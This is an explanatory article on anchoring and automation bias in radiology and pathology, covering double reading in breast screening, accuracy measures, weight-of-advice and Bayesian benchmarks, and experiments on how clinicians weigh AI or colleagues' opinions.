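# Anchoring and automation bias when clinicians read after a colleague or an AI system

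## How images are read, and what anchoring and automation bias are

Anchoring and automation bias are systematic errors of judgement that can affect clinicians who already know a colleague's or an artificial intelligence (AI) system's conclusion when they interpret a scan. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first opinion or number encountered, and adjusting too little when later evidence disagrees. Automation bias means favouring a computer's output over one's own evidence, and so repeating the computer's errors. Psychologists described anchoring in laboratory experiments on estimation, and automation bias in aviation research. Both matter in radiology because a radiologist reading an image usually has an earlier report, and often a colleague's decision or the output of an AI system.

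Radiologists also make mistakes without any such influence. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an everyday error rate of 3–5% of the studies radiologists report. Most of these errors (60–80%) are perceptual, meaning the radiologist did not notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. The rest are cognitive, meaning the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged it. An earlier opinion can contribute to either kind of error, since it may affect where a reader looks or how they interpret what they see.

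### One mammogram, from the X-ray to the decision

Breast screening is a good example because several people read the same images in a fixed order and a database records each reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes the Scottish service, which invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Staff take two X-ray images (mammograms) of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The first reader, who may be a radiologist or another specially trained practitioner, examines these four images alongside any earlier mammograms to check for changes. The reader then chooses one of four options: return the woman to routine screening, repeat the images because their quality is poor, recall her (call her back for further tests) because she reported symptoms, or recall her because the images show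 a possible cancer.

In double reading, a second reader assesses the same images as the first. This is mandatory in England under NHS England's guidance *Breast screening* (2024) and standard in Europe, whereas in the United States one radiologist normally reads alone. Double reading can find additional cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening mammograms. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer.

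How much the second reader knows about the first reader's decision varies from place to place. Blinding means hiding an earlier reader's decision until the next reader has recorded a judgement. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), the English screening software offers blinding as an option, and when a service switches it on, the second reader sees only the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion. The second reader can still learn the decision from paper notes. In Scotland, second readers start out blinded but may choose to see the first reader's assessment and who made it.

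When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a small group. In Scotland the arbiter sees both earlier assessments. Some English services also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall, to lower a high recall rate. Arbitration can spare women unnecessary tests, but it cannot add to the cancers the readers found, because a case that both readers passed as normal does not ordinarily go to arbitration.

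An AI output can enter at any of these steps and take several forms. According to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, mammography software commonly marks a suspicious spot and scores how likely cancer is at that site. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, also placed marks on mammograms. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who, on a busy day, read a 44-year-old woman's mammogram as normal. A current AI system, run afterwards, marked an area in the right breast with a 38% likelihood of malignancy, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer. Such a score still needs interpreting, because 38% is far above the roughly 1% of screened women who have the disease, even though it can sound like "probably not cancer".

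Other systems propose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, where the numbers from 1 to 5 indicate increasing suspicion. Systems that generate text can draft the report for the radiologist to correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the underlying output warrants, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

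In AI-first reading, the AI output appears before or with the images. In AI-second reading, it appears only after the reader has recorded a judgement. In unaided reading, the reader sees no AI output. AI can also replace the second human reader. England began testing these arrangements on a large scale in November 2026, when it launched a £10 million trial of AI-assisted screening due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

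### How to count right and wrong decisions

Most of the evidence on both biases consists of a few accuracy measures, which can be defined using one set of real counts. Cooper and colleagues followed 382,490 women in England whose second reader was blinded. They counted a woman as having cancer if it was detected through screening or within the following three years.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
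|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 3,399 | 11,750 | 15,149 |
| Not recalled | 724 | 366,617 | 367,341 |
| Total | 4,123 | 378,367 | 382,490 |

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the readers recalled, was 82.4% (3,399 of 4,123). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall, was 96.9% (366,617 of 378,367). Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.4% (3,399 of 15,149). The recall rate was 4.0% (15,149 of all 382,490 women). The researchers treated women without follow-up data as free of cancer, so the true sensitivity may be somewhat lower.

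Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is this rare. A reader who recalled no one would be right about 98.9% of these women but miss every cancer. Studies therefore need to report both sensitivity and specificity, and something that influences readers can improve one while worsening the other.

The same terms apply to software. An output is a false positive if it marks or scores something as suspicious when it is not cancer, and a false negative if it leaves a cancer unmarked or gives it a low suspicion score.

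### Anchoring

The term "anchoring" goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and Tversky and Kahneman found that they typically adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel gave 10 and 45 in the group whose wheel gave 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

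People can anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result. By the same logic, a radiologist can anchor on her own first impression as well as on a colleague's report.

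Anchoring is harder to demonstrate in a clinic than with a wheel of fortune, because a colleague's report usually contains a good deal of information and the wheel contains none. Chotai and colleagues illustrate anchoring with a woman whose calcifications (small calcium deposits) a radiologist read as benign in 2015. Five years later a different radiologist noted that they had slowly increased in number and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The case is consistent with anchoring on the earlier report, but it cannot show that anyone would have acted sooner without that report. Showing that would require comparing readers who saw an earlier opinion with readers who did not.

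### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in a 1996 book chapter, drawing on research into how flight crews use automated aids. Mosier and colleagues later defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the user relies on the machine's answer instead of checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software, uses this wording as the formal definition.

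Automation bias produces two kinds of user error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as adopting a wrong category that the AI suggested. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark has made a commission error. A false-negative output can lead to either kind. If the software shows nothing and the radiologist overlooks the tumour, she has made an omission error. If it labels a visible tumour benign and she lowers her own rating to match, she has made a commission error.

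*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the events, and the aided participants missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for the unaided participants. On another six events, the aid gave a direction that the instruments contradicted. Aided participants followed these directions 3.92 times out of six on average, and all but one person did so at least once.

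The aided group in that experiment still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. Participants underestimated the aid, believing it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong directions. So a user's stated trust in a system may poorly predict how much they defer to it. The participants were students doing a game-like computer task, and the commission errors have no control group, because the unaided group received no directions to follow. But researchers have since recorded both kinds of error in professional pilots, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their literature review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that imperfect decision aids lead to both.

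### Where the two overlap, and what they are not

Anchoring requires only an earlier opinion, from any source. Automation bias is reliance on a machine, whose output may come before or after the reader's own judgement. A second reader who repeats a colleague's mistake (an alliterative error) may be anchoring, but this is not automation bias because no machine is involved. A reader who overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing shows automation bias, although there may have been no number or diagnosis to anchor on. When the AI output comes after the reader's own judgement, the two biases have opposite effects, because anchoring keeps the reader too close to the first judgement and automation bias moves the reader too far towards the machine's output.

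Anchoring and automation bias are hard to tell apart in AI-first reading, because the first opinion the reader sees comes from the AI. Some researchers treat anchoring on AI advice as one facet of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both in a single experiment, and the two measures differ mostly in how they were calculated from the same answers. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction in view. They counted automation bias as the cases in which an expert had been right alone but went wrong with faulty AI guidance, and found a rate of about 7%. For anchoring, they modelled how strongly the AI's number influenced the final estimate, a measure related to weight of advice, and found that its influence was nearly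 as large as that of the expert's own first estimate.

Two other biases often appear in the same lists. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a diagnosis one already favours, wherever that diagnosis came from. Satisfaction of search is the tendency to look less carefully for further abnormalities after finding the first. The categories overlap in practice. For example, *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) counts repeating an earlier reader's mistake as a form of confirmation bias. Brady reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre, in which satisfaction of search accounted for 22% and uncritical reliance on a previous report for 6%. Those errors came from conferences on problem cases, where reviewers assigned the causes afterwards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often either happens in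 ordinary work.

### Why influence is not in itself an error

A good second opinion ought to change some judgements. In the table of counts, about 1.1% of all the women had cancer, compared with 22.4% of the recalled women. A recall multiplies the odds of cancer by the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, which is 0.824 / 0.031, or roughly 26. A clinician who knew of the recall and ignored it would be discarding strong evidence.

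However, a second reader should not apply that whole factor on top of her own reading. She is looking at the same four images as the first reader, so she already has much of the information that the colleague's opinion could give her. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people feel most confident when their sources agree, and that sources often agree because they are redundant, which makes combining them improve accuracy less than combining independent sources would. In double reading, a second reader who defers to the first may well improve her own score but still make the pair less useful, because cases on which they agree usually skip arbitration.

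Bias means that advice has too much influence on the reader. To detect it, researchers need to know the true diagnosis and what the reader would have decided without the advice. The clearest sign is a negative consultation, in which the reader changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after advice. Researchers also need to weigh these against the cases in which advice corrected a mistake. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts' overall performance improved with the AI despite a 7% rate of negative consultations. Counting negative consultations also misses the cases in which a reader keeps a wrong judgement when the advice was right.

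## How much weight a second opinion gets, and how much it should get

To find out how far an opinion moves someone, researchers usually ask for an estimate, show an adviser's estimate and then allow a revision. They summarise the revision as the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

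Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 45%. She has moved 25 of the 50 percentage points between her first estimate and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A radiologist who stayed at 20% would score 0, and one who adopted the 70% would score 1.

### Where the measures fail

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It can also give weights below 0 or above 1. If the radiologist goes past the advice to 95%, her weight is 1.5, and if she reacts against it and drops to 10%, her weight is −0.2. Researchers often change weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

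A normalised variant stays within the range by using absolute distances:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The move from 20% to 45% still scores 0.5, but the variant doesn't record the direction of the move. The radiologist who overshoots to 95% scores 0.75, the same as if she had stopped at 57.5%, and the one who retreats to 10% scores a positive 0.14. The variant is still undefined when all three numbers are the same.

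Both formulas measure movement, not whether it was wise. The negative-consultation rate addresses that, but it depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 readings. Alone, the reader gets 15 of those 20 right, but after seeing the AI's answer switches to the wrong one in 6 of the 15. The rate is 6% of all readings, 30% of the readings with wrong advice, or 40% of the readings in which a negative consultation could have happened. Rates from two studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

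### How much weight people give

People tend to discount advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 in general advice-taking research, where the typical participant is a student answering general knowledge questions or making forecasts. Clinicians may behave differently. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 British general practitioners 20 descriptions of hypothetical patients with symptoms that could suggest bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk, saw the estimate from QCancer, a statistical risk calculator, and could then revise their own. Their first estimates differed from the calculator's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and they moved about 10 points towards it. The mean weight of advice was 0.54.

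Few individual responses were close to that mean. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of responses and adopted its figure completely in 27%. They gave its figure a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12%. Doctors who were more certain of their first estimate changed it less. Half of the doctors had read an explanation of how researchers built and validated the calculator, but this made no clear difference to how much they changed their estimates.

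Clinicians may also give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a colleague. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, doctors and nurses gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice a weight of 0.31.

It is less obvious whether any of these weights is too high or too low. Rosbach and colleagues read 0.54 as moderate anchoring on the algorithm, while Pálfi and colleagues present it as good news because doctors were willing to use a helpful tool. The usual yardstick is 0.5, because averaging two estimates gives the best accuracy when the adviser is another person picked at random from the same population. That reasoning doesn't apply to a validated calculator. The case descriptions contained only information relevant to QCancer's calculation, so the doctors had little extra knowledge to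 add, and a weight well above 0.5 might have served them better.

### How much weight advice deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more general benchmark. It is simplest in terms of odds:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the reader's evidence × likelihood ratio of the AI output, given what the reader has already seen

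A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is when the disease is present than when it is absent. The factor of 26 for a recall in English breast screening was a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The reader sees a suspicious finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. The AI also reports a suspicious result which, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 10. The correct conclusion depends on how much of the AI's evidence the reader already has.

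| What the AI adds to the reader's evidence | Additional likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence | 10 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Partly new evidence | 3 | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| Nothing new | 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |

If the AI's opinion rests only on the same shadow the reader saw, its agreement adds no information and the probability stays at 9%. A reader who multiplies the odds by 10 twice has counted that shadow twice and believes the probability is 50%. Economists use the term "signal dependence neglect" for the mistake of treating the two opinions as independent when both rest on the same image.

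The example also shows a limit of the weight of advice. The reader alone and the AI alone would each estimate 9%, so the formula is undefined, and averaging the two estimates gives 9%. But if the two had used different evidence, the right answer would be 50%, far above both estimates.

Overlap between two readers' evidence can even reverse the direction in which the second opinion should move the first. Suppose 15% of patients have some abnormality, a radiologist's own look at the X-ray suggests a 50% chance of it, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is twice the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise her estimate to about 71%. But if the AI's estimate is usually 60% for X-rays that look this suspicious to her, then 30% is low, and she should lower her estimate instead.

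*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically what happens when a person double counts information they share with an AI, at different levels of AI ability. When a weak AI largely repeats what the person already knows, double counting makes the pair perform worse than the person alone, and greater trust in the AI makes this worse. A better AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. Above a certain level of ability, the AI performs best alone because the person mainly adds noise, but that level is higher when the person trusts the AI more.

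### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first issued in 2023, revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared professional radiologists with the Bayesian benchmark. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used old chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients.

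The experiment had a two-by-two design. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. For each possible abnormality, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Because radiologists differ greatly in skill, the researchers ran three versions of the experiment to compare how the same person read the same X-ray with and without AI. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw each patient's case only once, in one of the four conditions. Another 33 radiologists read 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the AI's answer. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. The results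 were similar across the three versions.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of a fixed list of abnormalities and does not use the clinical history. The radiologists learned how it worked and how it had performed against other radiologists, and studied its output on 50 example patients before they began.

No definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists who also read every case. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the panel's average probability estimate exceeded 50%.

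The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (areas of lung that look white because something other than air fills them) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers compared readers by area under the curve, the probability that a random case with the abnormality gets a higher score than a random case without it. The AI reached 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' own reports with the AI's would have reached 0.88, better than 86% of them.

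When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's verdict. They also took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

The gains and losses in accuracy from seeing AI output cancel out on average. When the AI rated an abnormality as unlikely, with a probability below 20%, radiologists were more accurate with its output than without it. When the probability was in the middle of the range, they were less accurate with it. AI output also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and made those who had been confident that nothing was there less accurate. Extra information cannot reduce average accuracy for someone who combines evidence correctly, so the losses indicate that the radiologists combined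 it incorrectly.

### Two mistakes that occur together

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without AI. In simplified form it is:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + d × log(odds from the reader's own evidence)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, with b as the weight on the AI's evidence and d as the weight on the reader's own. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and works out the AI's likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. The researchers call it automation neglect when a reader gives the AI less weight than her own evidence (b < d), and automation bias when she gives it more (b > d).

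The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it assumed that radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap between the two fitted much worse. So the radiologists seem to have given the AI's evidence too little weight and also failed to notice that they already had much of it.

The earlier example can show how the two mistakes interact, although its 1% disease rate is far from the conditions of the experiment. With a weight of 0.26, an AI likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Putting both estimated weights into the equation gives a final probability of about 19%. The correct probability is 50% if the AI's evidence was new and 9% if the AI had only detected the same shadow, so 19% is much too low in the first case and about twice the correct value in the second.

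Automation neglect on its own would not have made anyone worse off. A reader who gives her own evidence full weight and the AI's too little adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. She will leave some decisions unchanged that she should have changed, but an ideal reader would also have made every change she does make. Signal dependence neglect is more dangerous because it can move her judgment in the wrong direction.

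Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting the unaided readings into three groups according to what the theory predicted. In 25% of readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would still move in the right direction without overshooting, and AI output reduced the distance from the panel's verdict by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22%, such a radiologist would move in the wrong direction, and the distance grew by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, the direction would be right but overshooting was possible, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by group size, these effects sum to almost zero. The researchers calculated that an ideal reader would have benefited from the AI in all three groups.

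### Underweighting AI and still being misled by it

As Agarwal and colleagues define the terms, automation neglect is the opposite of automation bias. But their b is an average over all cases, so a small value does not rule out harm in the cases where the AI is wrong, which is the usual concern about automation bias. Suppose a radiologist correctly leans against a diagnosis, putting its probability at 45%, and the AI wrongly puts it at 80%. Even a weight of advice of 0.3 moves her to 55.5%. If she acts on anything above 50%, she has made a commission error and the case counts as a negative consultation.

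The weight may also vary from case to case. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for "data-generating process"), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. After each first estimate, an AI assistant gave only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". The AI was right 76% of the time, and the participants alone were right 61% of the time. Fitting the radiologists' equation to these data again gave automation neglect, with b = 0.51 and d = 0.78.

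However, a simpler rule described the participants much better: people whose estimate already agrees with the AI's verdict keep it, and people whose estimate contradicts the verdict move a little over half the way to 50%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 42% for the equation. Under it, someone at 50% does not move when the AI's verdict is "over 21", although Bayes' rule would take her to 73% if the AI's evidence were independent of hers. Someone who starts at 10% moves to 32%, when Bayes' rule would take her only to 23%. So people can neglect an AI on average and still overreact when it sharply contradicts their own estimate. Kovach and colleagues found suggestive signs of the same pattern when they reanalysed the radiologists' data.

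They also raise a problem with the benchmark. The correct revision depends on how the AI's errors relate to the user's own, which the user rarely knows. If users could hold any belief about the AI, almost any revision could be rational, except a move away from complete certainty. "Neglect" is therefore best understood to mean that radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than the data justified. This may reflect a reasonable but mistaken belief about the AI rather than stubbornness or irrationality.

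The estimated value of the AI's output depends in turn on the reference standard. Judged against the expert panel, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the pooled judgement of the other participants, it outperformed only 43% to 48%. The pattern of help and harm held under this and several other checks, so it is better supported than the claim that the AI outperformed most of the radiologists.

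The task may also have missed part of automation bias, because the radiologists had to give a probability for each abnormality on a list, which probably discouraged omission errors.

### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI on the two main categories. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict who benefits, using data on 140 participants in the same experiment across 15 abnormalities. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's reported probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4, enough to change a radiologist's rank in accuracy among colleagues.

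Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Neither did unaided skill, although AI is commonly assumed to help weaker readers most. The AI's accuracy on the case did matter, because wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

Yu and colleagues also show how researchers can wrongly conclude that weak readers gain most from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, this return to the average looks like a benefit of AI. In these data, the error produced a strong but spurious relationship between low skill and improvement, which disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

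Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies the finding about skill. He analysed all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate gained more from AI, and among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more. That makes sense, because someone who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to give way. But the differences are small. Average accuracy across the 15 abnormalities rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a radiologist whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more. The association with calibration was not statistically significant under some other reasonable measures, or in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

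### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's, one remedy is to stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to delegate cases when a hospital can run the AI first. Depending on the AI's score, the hospital can let the AI decide alone, send the case to a radiologist who does not see the score, or send it to one who does. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and that the AI costs nothing. Based on the radiologists' own choices, they also assumed that a false positive is half as bad as a false negative.

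The best division of cases rarely has a radiologist read with the AI's output. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its output helped radiologists, but the AI did even better alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its output. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and read most of them without AI output. With ideal readers, by contrast, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, even if a missed finding cost $10,000, and nearly all the rest would go to a radiologist who could see its score.

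Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this calculation. It handles one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist who opens an X-ray for one reason may notice something else. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way under the new system, though they might well guess that any case they receive is difficult. The AI was a 2019 classifier that gives only a list of probabilities. A more accurate AI would probably take over more cases, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to generative AI.

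The argument for separating people and AI also weakens if radiologists learn to use the AI's output better over time, and a short experiment can reveal little of that learning. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. They rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year, although some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all.

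The radiologists may have learned how much weight the AI deserved, or they may have become more deferential. Rates of agreement cannot distinguish these explanations. Follow-up scans partly check the cases where a radiologist diagnosed a clot and the AI did not. In 54% of these scans, taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot within that time.

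## How a colleague's reading influences the next reader

In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith introduced the term "alliterative error" for a mistake that passes from one reading to the next. As Cooper and colleagues summarise it, one radiologist misses an abnormality or overstates the importance of a harmless finding, and a later reader reaches the same wrong conclusion. Smith suggested that this happens because radiologists look up the earlier results before making up their own minds and then tend to conform to their peers. A radiologist can also repeat her own error when she returns to images she has already reported.

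This error is also called satisfaction of report. In *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*, Onder, Yarasir and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a man who had a history of cancer of the larynx. His follow-up neck CT scans also showed the tops of his lungs, where the reports consistently described scarring. A nodule was slowly growing inside the scarred area on the right, and the radiologists missed it repeatedly until it was large. A biopsy showed lung cancer. Onder and colleagues blame both reliance on the earlier reports and a failure to compare the new images with the old ones.

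The case suggests how an earlier conclusion can influence the next reader. It sets an expectation, because "scarring" is a ready explanation for anything irregular at the top of the lung. The reader may also look less carefully at an area that a colleague has already explained. She may be reluctant to disagree, since she may have to justify contradicting a colleague and, in double reading, would create work for an arbiter.

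If disagreeing with a colleague is difficult, it should be most difficult for junior readers, and de Vries and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Scotland. They studied 83,265 screening cases read by 81 pairings of 11 readers. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, and less with those who were less experienced. The correlation between agreement and the difference in experience (second reader minus first) was −0.40.

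Reading order mattered too. Four of the ten readers whom de Vries and colleagues could test agreed with the same partners at significantly different rates depending on whether they read first or second. If the two readers were working independently, they should agree about equally often in either order. This is indirect evidence of influence, because the researchers could not tell when a second reader had chosen to look at the first reader's decision.

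### Why two readers need to be independent

A second reader helps most when she catches the cancers the first reader missed. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and each reader, working alone, misses 20% of the cancers. The first reader misses 200. If the second reader's misses are independent of the first's, she misses 20% of those 200, so the pair misses 40 cancers, or 4% of the total.

Suppose the second reader copies half of the first reader's misses and judges the other half for herself. She misses the 100 she copied and 20 of the remaining 100. The pair misses 120 cancers, or 12%, three times as many as before.

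An audit of each reader's individual performance might not reveal the problem. If the second reader copies half of all the first reader's decisions, she also copies half of the 800 correct recalls. She judges the other 400 of those women herself and misses 80. Together with the 120 cancers that both readers miss, that makes 200, so her own miss rate is still 20%.

Even blinded readers are not fully independent, because they read the same images. Their misses already overlap heavily, and copying would add to that overlap. In Cooper and colleagues' blinded group, first readers detected 3,066 of 4,123 cancers and second readers detected 3,226. If their misses had been independent, both readers would have missed about 6% of the cancers, but 17.6% went undetected. Some of these tumours were probably invisible at the time, since the total includes cancers diagnosed up to three years later, and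 arbiters may have dismissed others that one reader had spotted.

### A random number presented as a colleague's estimate

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested whether a worthless opinion could mislead radiologists if it seemed to come from a colleague. They ran two experiments at annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America, with 27 participants in total. About half were mammography specialists, and the rest were trainees or worked in other areas of radiology.

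In the first experiment, 12 radiologists each judged 12 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Before each one, a percentage appeared on the screen for two seconds. The researchers described it as another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram showed cancer, but a computer had generated it at random. The radiologist then used a slider to enter her own estimate before seeing the image. Next she viewed the mammogram for a set time, from 0.2 seconds to a minute, and entered a final estimate.

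The initial estimates followed the random numbers closely (correlation 0.68). The final estimates had no detectable relationship with whether the mammogram showed cancer (area under the curve 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5).

Branch and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 15 other radiologists, to test whether radiologists could recognise the cancers under such conditions at all. The radiologists saw a random number before half of the mammograms and two dashes before the rest. The area under the curve was 0.48 with the number, again at chance, and 0.71 without it, so they could do the task to some extent when they saw no number.

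The effect is striking, but the study's design probably exaggerated it. The correlation of 0.68 is weak evidence of bias because the radiologists had no other information when they gave their first estimate, so it was sensible to follow the number. They also had to commit to that estimate before they saw the image, which radiologists do not normally do, and this may have increased its influence on them.

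The final estimates are more informative. In the second experiment, when the radiologists had seen a number, each additional percentage point in the initial estimate was associated with about half a point more in the final one. Branch and colleagues also report that high initial estimates tended to come down and low ones to go up. They interpret this as anchoring, but the same pattern would appear if the final estimates were unrelated to the initial ones.

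Each radiologist in the second experiment made only about six judgements with a number and six without, too few to measure anyone's accuracy, so the researchers pooled the answers. Pooling treats one person's 40% as equivalent to another's, which can hide real ability if people use the slider differently. Even without a number, the radiologists' final estimates were only about 9 percentage points higher for cancers than for normal mammograms after adjustment for other factors, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers found no effect of viewing time, but with so little data they could have missed one.

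The radiologists also had good reason to trust the number because they believed a colleague had produced it. Branch and colleagues call their result a proof of principle and expect the effect to be subtler under most conditions.

### Second opinions on skin biopsies

A larger trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore and colleagues, 2022), used more realistic material from another specialty. It studied how doctors who diagnose skin disease under the microscope read melanocytic lesions, which are growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of five sets of 18 biopsies. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 149 doctors first read their slides without an earlier report, then read them again a year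 or more later with access to one.

Across 5,322 interpretations, doctors tended to give a more severe diagnosis when the earlier one was more severe, and a milder one when it was milder (dermsquared, 2022). Some abandoned a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one, which is called a negative consultation.

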